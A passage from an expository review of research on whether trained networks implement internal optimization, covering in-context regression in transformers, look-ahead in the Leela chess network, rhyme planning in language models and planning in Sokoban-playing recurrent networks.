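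GD++ matched a network that applied one layer twice, even off-distribution. For a network with five different layers, the researchers had to fit a separate step size and correction for each layer, ten numbers in all. The match was again close on familiar problems but worsened far from the training range. This agreement is less convincing than the agreement for a single layer, because the researchers adopted GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to match, and GD++ has more numbers to adjust.

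### Writing out the steps

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, proved how much one linear attention layer can do with and without intermediate steps. Its task is to output the hidden weights themselves. If it must answer immediately, its best strategy is a single gradient step of size N/(N + d + 1), where d is the number of weights. Their formulas imply that the remaining share of the squared error is then

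(d + 1) / (N + d + 1)

With 20 weights and 40 examples, one plain gradient step leaves 34 percent of the error. The transformer trained by Garg and colleagues left only 0.06 percent on problems of the same size, so it must have done something much better than one such step.

The same layer can take many steps if it writes each updated list of weights into its input and then processes the longer input. Huang and colleagues proved that training can teach it to do this, and that a number of steps proportional to log d is enough to recover the weights almost exactly. The trained layer also works on inputs with a different distribution, provided that all their curvatures satisfy

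δ/η ≤ λ ≤ (2 − δ)/η

for some fixed δ above zero. This condition is equivalent to |1 − ηλ| ≤ 1 − δ, which means that every step removes at least a share δ of the error in every direction. With η = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the curvatures must lie between 0.2 and 3.8. A curvature of 1 is allowed, but a curvature of 5 is excluded for every δ, because the upper limit is always below 4.

This is how gradient descent should generalize, including its limits. However, the training data contained the intermediate results of real gradient descent, and most of the layer's weights started at zero. The theorem therefore proves that a transformer can learn the procedure from demonstrations, but not that one trained only on final answers will discover it.

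### Tests on standard transformers

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on problems with 5 unknown weights and 20 equations. They then tested it with those unknown weights, and hence the outputs, ten times as large and the input distribution unchanged. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸.

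A fixed number of gradient steps from zero is a linear method, so multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies its predictions by ten and its squared error by at most 100. The transformer's error rose by a million times that factor. An unsuitable step size can't explain the difference, because a step size that is safe for these inputs is safe for outputs of any size.

Liu and colleagues found that the transformers also failed to reach high precision on familiar problems. Making the networks deeper helped at first, but 32 and 64 layers performed about the same. The best squared error was about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent keeps improving until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic, where the error is almost a million times lower.

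One reason is that gradient descent has to multiply numbers from its input, and softmax attention is bad at this. The output of a softmax layer is a weighted average of values, each a linear function of the input. The output can therefore grow no faster than the input, whereas making a number ten times as large makes its square a hundred times as large. Liu and colleagues proved that a single softmax layer can't represent squaring exactly for all inputs. In practice, even an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply had a squared error of about 10⁻⁶.

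*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) tests transformers on inputs in new directions. The problems had 20 dimensions, but all the training inputs lay in a 10-dimensional subspace. The trained transformer did well on new problems with inputs in that subspace and badly on inputs from the other ten dimensions. Least squares works equally well in both, and so would gradient descent, because the inputs were equally spread out in both and the curvatures were therefore similar. Restricting the hidden weights to a subspace, instead of the inputs, gave similar results.

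Hill and colleagues suggest that earlier tests gave more favourable results because the shift occurred within a prompt, between the examples and the query. In their own tests, the whole prompt differed from the training prompts.

This result rules out a general regression algorithm but is consistent with a narrower one. Suppose a linear attention layer is trained on inputs from the same ten dimensions. The parts of its weights that process the other ten dimensions never affect the training loss, so training does not adjust them. The layer could run perfect gradient descent within the training subspace and still give poor answers outside it. However, this does not fully explain the transformers' behavior. On inputs that mixed familiar and unfamiliar directions, their errors differed from those of least squares applied to the familiar part alone. Even on entirely familiar problems with plenty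 of examples, least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformers.

The network's activations also changed on unfamiliar prompts. On familiar prompts, the activations just before the output varied mainly along the same two directions. Hill and colleagues used these directions to define a region meant to hold 95 percent of familiar prompts. It contained 94 percent of new prompts of the familiar kind, but only 19 percent of prompts from the other ten dimensions. For a transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91 and 93 percent. The pattern therefore depends on the training data, and departures from it could signal that a prediction is unreliable.

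A third approach is to search for the inputs that mislead each method most. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues altered examples in the prompt to force a chosen wrong prediction. Altering a single example is enough to mislead one gradient step, because the prediction is a sum with one term per example. In the two-example problem above, changing the second output from −2 to about −131 raises the prediction from 3 to 100.

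If standard transformers ran gradient descent or least squares, prompts altered to mislead those algorithms should mislead the transformers too. Alterations designed for a linear attention layer failed against standard transformers, and alterations transferred poorly between transformers and least squares. They also transferred poorly between larger transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, although these networks were equally accurate on familiar problems. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that the same training recipe can produce different algorithms. It could also mean that the networks approximate one algorithm with different small errors, since a search for the worst inputs would find the ones where those errors matter most.

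### Generalizing beyond a spherical cap

Some standard transformers do generalize to regression problems outside their training distribution. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied problems with ten hidden weights, treated as an arrow from the centre of a sphere of radius 1 to its surface. They trained each transformer on arrows within a chosen angle φ of a fixed direction v, so the arrows ended in a cap on the surface. The cap is half the sphere at φ = 90 degrees and the whole sphere at 180 degrees. They then tested the transformers on arrows at every angle from v.

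Networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and got worse outside it, though those trained on caps of 45 degrees or more generalized somewhat. Above about 120 degrees, the networks did almost equally well everywhere, including on arrows pointing directly away from v. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees.

The Bayes-optimal predictor for these training problems cannot do this. It makes the best possible predictions on average for arrows drawn from the cap, because it considers every arrow in the cap and averages them according to how well each explains the examples. It gives no weight to arrows outside the cap, since they never occur in training. With φ = 120 degrees, every arrow w in the cap satisfies

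w · v ≥ cos 120° = −0.5

Any average of such arrows satisfies the same inequality, including the Bayes-optimal estimate. But the arrow that points directly away from v has w · v = −1, so the estimate is at least 0.5 away from it, however many examples the prompt contains. With the standard normal inputs used here, the expected squared error is the square of this distance, so it is at least 0.25, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

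The transformers trained on wide caps succeeded on such problems because they behaved much more like least squares, which makes no assumption about where the arrow points, than like the Bayes-optimal predictor. This departure from the optimum adds little error in training. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 percent of the sphere, so once a prompt contains enough examples, knowing that the arrow lies in the cap hardly ever helps. A narrow cap rules out far more directions, and the networks trained on narrow caps used this to beat least squares when a prompt had few examples, but the same specialization made them worse outside the cap.

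The change still came at about 120 degrees in three dimensions, where a cap of that size leaves out a quarter of the sphere. This is evidence against the suspicion that the networks generalized only because the cap left out too little to make the test hard. The change also came at about the same angle for networks with two, three and ten layers. Nobody has yet derived this angle from theory.

Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, varying the cap size and the number of distinct training arrows, from 4 to 2,048. To generalize well, the networks needed both a wide cap and enough arrows. With few arrows spread over a wide cap, they did badly even on new arrows from inside the cap.

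### Architecture and variety

The findings conflict less than the titles of the papers suggest, because the networks differed in architecture and in what their training covered.

Linear attention can multiply its inputs exactly, so it can easily represent a gradient step, and a single trained layer has few other ways to solve the problem. Softmax attention can only approximate the same step. Liu and colleagues tested how much architecture matters by training networks that can multiply exactly. Applied repeatedly, these networks reached a squared error of about 10⁻¹³, and their error on larger outputs was 10,000 times smaller than the standard transformer's. But they had learned from individual steps of gradient descent, with a special training procedure to reduce random noise. With standard training, their error on the same steps stayed around 10⁻⁵, so an architecture that can express the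 algorithm does not ensure that training produces it precisely.

An architecture that can implement gradient descent may also be able to implement a better method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) studies fitting a straight line to points. The best slope is C/V, where C measures how x and y vary together and V is the variance of x. Gradient descent needs only multiplication and addition, and approaches this ratio gradually. Layer normalization divides a vector by its standard deviation, which lets a transformer divide directly. If the vector contains V, a, −a and −V, with a much smaller than V, its standard deviation is about V/√2, so normalization turns a into about √2a/V.

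Hagiwara designed a two-layer linear attention network that fits lines this way, then trained a network of this type with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. The trained network mainly used the formula instead of gradient steps. The formula divides by V, so it has no step size that could become unsuitable when the spread of the inputs changes, but this version is accurate only when the prompt contains many examples. The network learned from exact least-squares answers, so one trained on noisy outputs might behave differently.

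Variety in training helps explain why the transformers of Goddard and colleagues generalized while those of Hill and colleagues did not. Even a narrow cap contains arrows with a component in every direction, so a network trained on it has to use all the inputs. A 10-dimensional subspace is missing half the directions. Goddard and colleagues similarly point out that the new problems in the subspace tests were orthogonal to every training problem, and so had no similarity to them by the usual measure.

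The cap experiments varied the arrows' direction but not their length, which was always 1, and the networks generalized perfectly only to shorter arrows. This fits the failure on outputs scaled up tenfold, which correspond to longer arrows. Training on outputs of many sizes might help, as random rescaling did for Celo2, but these experiments did not include it.

The evidence for internal gradient descent is strong for a single linear attention layer and reasonable for a few such layers. Standard transformers trained on regression clearly learn a method that works on new problems, but their failures don't match those of gradient descent or least squares. With enough variety in training, the method can still work well outside the training distribution, even if it isn't gradient descent.

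Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models relies on similar mechanisms, but they tested only small networks trained specifically for regression. A language model prompted with a few French words and their English translations has already learned both languages in training, so the examples may only indicate which task to perform. Garg and colleagues had noted this possibility and chose regression partly to avoid it, since a network can't have learned a new random list of weights in advance.

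### Layers with a built-in solver

Designers can also build the optimization algorithm into the network. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* proposed a Mesa layer that solves a least-squares problem exactly, but it had to process sequences one element at a time, which made training slow. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) redesigned the layer to run in parallel and used it in language models with up to a billion parameters.

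At each position, the layer looks for the matrix Φ that best predicts the values vᵢ from the keys kᵢ seen so far. Leaving out the factors that let it gradually forget older positions, it minimizes

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + a penalty on large entries of Φ

and applies the resulting Φ to the current query. It finds the answer with the conjugate gradient method, which calculates its step lengths from the problem at hand and so has no learned step size. The number of steps can vary, because the method continues until the error falls below a chosen tolerance. With zero steps, the layer reduces to linear attention.

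These properties avoid two of the failures described above. Larger keys raise the curvature but do not make the solver diverge, and making the values ten times as large makes the output exactly ten times as large. The penalty remains a weakness because it does not change with the data. With a single key dimension, it multiplies the least-squares answer by H/(H + Λ), where H is the sum of the squared keys and Λ is the strength of the penalty. If H is 100 and Λ is 1, the answer is about 1 percent too small. If the keys become ten times smaller, H falls to 1 and the answer is half what it should be.

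MesaNet predicted text better than both the other recurrent networks in the comparison and a transformer of the same basic design, at all three sizes tested. However, the transformer was better at recalling details from earlier in the text. MesaNet also needed more computation per word than the other recurrent networks, roughly in proportion to the number of solver steps.

The solver guarantees a good fit only to the keys and values it receives. The rest of the network has to learn how to turn words into keys and values, and how to use the layer's output. On unfamiliar text, the solver can correctly solve the wrong regression problem because those learned parts gave it the wrong one.

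## Look-ahead in a single forward pass

Unlike linear regression, chess has no known formula for the exact answer, so strong chess programs search for the best move. Researchers can train a network to output in one pass what such a search found. This makes chess a clean test of whether an amortized solver learns to search, because we know which direct optimizer produced the training answers and can run it on any new position to check the network.

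### Copying the result of a search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program based on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Leela's network guides the search with a policy, which suggests moves to explore, and a value, which predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The search returns more often to moves that score well on either output, and Leela then plays the most visited move.

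The visits also provide the training target for the policy. If the search visited move m N(m) times, the loss for that position is

loss = −Σₘ [N(m) / total visits] log π(m)

where π(m) is the probability that the policy gives to move m. If 80 of 100 visits went to a knight move, the loss is lowest when the policy gives that move 80 percent. A policy that learned this perfectly would reproduce the verdict of the search in every position, in one pass.

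In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran Stockfish 16, a leading conventional chess engine, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. The table shows ratings from a tournament between programs and results on 10,000 puzzles. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games.

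| Player | Searches when it plays | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The transformer can't have memorized most of the puzzles, because only 1.3 percent of their starting positions appeared in its training data. But it was still 412 points behind the engine it had learned from, and Ruoss and colleagues were unsure whether a larger network would close the gap.

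The transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings depend heavily on the opponents and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. The transformer also had help from Stockfish on Lichess in some overwhelmingly won positions, where on its own it tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game. Policy networks have improved since. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one with 191 million parameters that learned from Leela, and versions of Leela that use this network in their search have finished ahead of Stockfish in elite computer tournaments.

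We can't tell how a network chooses its moves from how well it plays. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small network while keeping the number of parameters fixed, since a search might proceed from layer to layer. The network solved 55 percent of puzzles with 2 layers, 80 percent with 8, 81 percent with 16 and 80 percent with 32. Adding layers helped up to a point, but it would help any computation that takes several steps, not just search.

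Their main transformer also relies on an outside program for part of the comparison. The transformer scores one legal move per pass, and the program picks the move with the highest score. Leela's policy scores all the moves in a single pass, so any comparison of continuations has to happen inside the network.

### The third move in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network for look-ahead. Look-ahead means representing future moves or positions and letting them affect the present choice. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It computes a move's final score from the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would also store information about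 future moves in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves more than a 10 percent chance. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict, which left about 22,500.

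In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela chooses the knight move because it leads to this checkmate, the activations on h4 should affect that choice, even though the knight moves to a different square.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They altered one piece or pawn in each puzzle so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that barely affected the small network's output, to focus the test on what Leela detects and the small network misses. They then copied Leela's activations on the altered puzzle into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)).

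Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which takes 50 percent to about 37 percent. This comparison excludes the altered square and the first move's landing square, which were bound to matter.

They next looked for how this information reaches the first move. Among the network's 360 attention heads, one in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

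Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, a rook on h4 would attack along its row and column, so they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4. Across puzzles that continue beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

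A simple probe trained to read the third move from the network's activations was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15 percent of the time on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They do not show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares that line with others. The puzzles were also a selected 2.5 percent of the original set, so the results don't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

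The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that just moved, compared with 47 percent before filtering. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were weaker and the single attention weight mattered less than the head's other weights combined, so the mechanism may be partly specialized for sacrifices.

### Longer and alternative lines

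*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move better from Leela's activations than from a random network's, but their accuracy was low, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

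Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head was most important when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head mattered much. In longer lines that do not end in checkmate, another head performed part of the layer-12 head's function.

A general search procedure would not obviously need separate machinery for these cases, so the results fit fairly well with the idea that Leela learned a collection of tactical patterns. But the layer-12 head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five, so at least some of the machinery works at different depths. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't show whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

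To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the landing square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A, and disrupting that of A's third move often made it more likely to play B. This is evidence that each first move's score depends on where its line leads, which distinguishes a search from a fixed rule for scoring moves.

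It is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so lowering B's score automatically raises A's probability. The comparison could happen entirely in the last step, when scores are converted to probabilities.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into simpler components, called features, and identified the 100 that most affected each of the two leading moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7 percent of their features. In positions where one move was the clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67 percent on average, but those for the other move by only 2 percent.

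The network appears to evaluate its leading candidate moves in parallel, with little information passing between them. Its output stage would favor this separation even without look-ahead, because it computes each move's score from the move's starting and destination squares.

### Solutions that the output rejects

A network can find the winning move in an earlier layer and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the same Leela network by feeding each layer's activations directly into the output stage to see what the network would play if it stopped there. The moves improved with depth, from a rating of 1117 after layer 11 to 1670 after the next-to-last layer and 2268 at the end.

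But Sandmann and colleagues, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, found 8,648 puzzles that some intermediate layer solved and the final output got wrong. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so such failures are common among hard puzzles. About 46 percent of the failed puzzles end in checkmate. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87 percent of them, and in 68 percent the network plays a quiet move instead.

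An intermediate layer could have found these moves by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the puzzles that the network failed. The third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Cutting the one attention weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Look-ahead therefore still occurred in many of the failed puzzles.

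To find out what overrode it, Sandmann and colleagues measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change the position, using Stockfish's old hand-written scores for properties such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured safe ones. They then reduced this preference for safe moves by adding a fixed vector, computed from ordinary positions rather than puzzles, to the activations. The best version, which makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, recovered the solutions to 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles.

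With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so the change must do more than release answers the network had already found. Attacking moves often solve puzzles, so a push towards attack would help even where the network had not suppressed the answer. However, random vectors of the same size did not produce the gain, and the final layers do lower the rank of moves that earlier layers had ranked first.

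Lin and colleagues studied a position that shows how such a rejection can work. White can give checkmate at once, but the network ranks a pawn capture first, at 35.8 percent, and gives the checkmate 28.8 percent. When they removed the feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, the checkmate rose to 90.6 percent. The pawn plays no part in the checkmate, but its presence made the network treat White's queen as protected, which made the network less likely to move the queen.

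The training objective does not seem to explain these failures. Leela learns to match a search rather than to solve puzzles, but when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the failed puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average. Training would therefore have taught the network the right answer if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. The preference for safe moves presumably helps the network in ordinary games, and it carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

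Miłosz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Chessformer network. When it failed a puzzle, the right move was its second-ranked move 71 percent of the time. Further training through self-play without search raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 94.9 percent and did not reduce its playing strength. Training on puzzles alone improved tactics the most but lowered its rating by about 260 points. A network that always played the sacrifices it found would apparently solve more puzzles but be a worse player.

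An internal algorithm therefore need not determine the output. In the failed puzzles, the network looks ahead successfully in an earlier layer but does not act on the result, which internal search would require it to do. Researchers cannot predict behaviour just by finding such an algorithm, or conclude from a wrong answer alone that the algorithm is missing or broken.

### Unusual positions and Chess960

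In Chess960 (Fischer random chess), the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, so memorized openings help little. A search program needs no new knowledge to play it, because the pieces move as usual and checkmate still wins. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest transformer, with 9 million parameters, against other programs on Lichess. Its rating was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point gap is only a rough measure of how much weaker the transformer is at Chess960.

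Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran more controlled tests in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network could choose any move, legal or not.

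| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 92.6% |
| Puzzles with excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 89.0% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 37.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.2% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 66.4% |
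| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

The network had clearly learned rules of movement that extend to positions it had never seen. The quality of its moves is harder to judge from this table. Many opening moves are about equally good, so a low match with Stockfish's first choice in Chess960 partly reflects choices among moves of similar quality. The same is true of the last row, where White has an enormous advantage and many moves probably win. Puzzles are a fairer test because they have only one good answer. The network completely solved 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles and 54.7 percent of those with excluded combinations, a small drop.

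The gap between ordinary chess and Chess960 was larger in whole games against Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues played the network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest settings. It finished 115 rating points above Stockfish's level 2 in ordinary chess, but 124 points below it in Chess960. On Lichess, where its opponents included people, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose the benefit of familiar openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

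The last test, Horde, changes the objective as well. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece, but the network's input did not include this new goal. The network came last among six players, 360 points below a version of Stockfish's level 2 adapted to the game, although about 96 percent of its moves were legal. As Black it still won 76 of 250 games, perhaps because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too.

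Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed the large transformer of Ruoss and colleagues for human concepts such as control of the centre. Probes trained only on ordinary chess positions were less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions, by 4 to 11 percentage points with the best method. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on memorized patterns, but part of the drop may come from the probes' training rather than from the network.

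We can't tell from these tests whether look-ahead fails in unusual positions. A network could trace the consequences of a move correctly and then misjudge the resulting position, because it learned to judge positions from ordinary games. Repeating the patching tests on Chess960 puzzles would help distinguish this error from a failure of look-ahead. Cruz lists look-ahead in unfamiliar positions and under modified rules as a question for future work.

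### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per pass, and sometimes the right choice depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts this as planning only if the model has an internal representation of the later word that causes it to write that word. Of five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded on simple tasks like this. The smaller models also contained features that favoured the right answer, but still failed.

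Rhyming is a harder test because the planned word is further away. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after finishing the first line of a couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts the second. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no such planning when the much smaller Gemma-2-2B wrote a valid poem on a similar task. Gemma planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern. Sometimes it planned towards a wrong answer, or chose the wrong one of several competing plans.

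*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested rhyming in three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. If the first line ends in "fright", a model could select "night" at the line break, or it could start the second line without selecting a rhyme and use "fright" to find one when it needs it. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from those at later positions, which looks like planning.

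Ma and Rui got a different result from patching, in which they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then switched to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. This figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has an error range of 48 to 78 percent. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy information from the first line's last word to the line break.

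In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect. In those two models, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, so they were attending back to that word. The probes had found information at the line break, but the models did not use it to choose the rhyme.

The two results on Qwen models are compatible. A model has to choose correctly between "a" and "an" before it produces the noun, but it can wait until the end of a line to choose a rhyme. Training puts little pressure on it to plan earlier than necessary.

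Choosing a word in advance is also much simpler than working through a sequence of moves. Xu and colleagues found that, in the star-shaped maps described earlier, larger language models mainly handled more roads leading out of the centre, but not roads that were much longer.

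## Networks that can compute for longer

A recurrent network avoids the fixed depth of a single pass by applying the same layers repeatedly. It keeps a working state, s, and each step updates the state with the same weights:

s ← F(s, x)

An output stage turns the state into an answer after K steps, and the user can choose K when the problem arrives. Newton's method for square roots has this form, with the current guess as its state. It needed two steps for x = 2.25 but eight for x = 10,000.

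This makes it easy to test a network by giving it more computation. Extra steps should help it solve harder problems without spoiling its answers to problems it has already solved. Processes other than search can also pass this test, so researchers have to look inside the network too. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Thinking before the first push

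In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reinforcement learning to train networks to play Sokoban. The networks received rewards for placing boxes and solving levels, but had no example solutions or built-in model of the game. The most successful design, called DRC, has three layers whose memory is laid out like the board. It runs these layers three times before each move and carries the memory over to the next move. It solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels, compared with 96 percent for a large network without recurrence. On levels with seven boxes, which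 never occurred in training, its performance fell by only 3.5 percent.

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time by making the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same while the network kept updating its memory. The success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 percent. A recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board did not improve.

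In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a network of the same design. Six extra steps of computation raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. On the levels the network solved only with extra time, it placed its first box about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The extra time apparently let it form a longer plan before making a push it couldn't undo.

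They also found that the network gives itself more time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, and making the network compute for six steps before its first move removed about three quarters of the early ones. In another experiment, they made the network stand still whenever it would have started a circle. In at least 60 percent of levels, its next 30 moves were the same as those it had made after the circle. Some circles may be accidents, but most seem to give the network time to compute.

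A network can also perform this well without repeating its layers. When Guez and colleagues used nine different layers once instead of three layers three times, the network learned more slowly but eventually solved more medium-difficulty levels, 94 percent against 91.5. Both versions kept a memory between moves, which seems to reduce the depth needed within each move. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks with about the same computation per move. The best network with memory had four layers and earned more reward than the best one without memory, which had eight.

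The nine-layer network solved 80 percent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94 percent but took 10 hours.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside the network. They trained probes on the activations for each square to predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board. While the agent stood still for five steps, the plan that the probes decoded became steadily more accurate.

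They then changed the network's plan to test whether its behaviour would follow. They built levels in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route, and added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to favour the long one. When they changed the last layer, the network pushed the box the long way 81 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for random vectors of similar size. The same method sent the player along a longer route 99 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for random vectors.

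In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network constructs these plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. They found that 59 of them store planned paths. If a box has to move down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. Other channels hold moves for later, so the network can plan to push one box rightward through a square and then push another box down through the same square.

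Small tables of weights called kernels, which combine the numbers on neighbouring squares, do most of the work:

1. The first kernels mark a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these marks by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight paths more strongly than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
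4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

One level shows the third step clearly. The path growing back from the target went straight on at a junction and hit a wall. The negative signal travelled back towards the junction, and the path then grew in the other direction and met the one coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the number at the wall to be positive, the network kept its first path and planned to push the box through the wall.

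They also erased the contents of chosen channels at every step, which removed any plan stored there. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the number of levels solved by 58 percent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 11 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41 percent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

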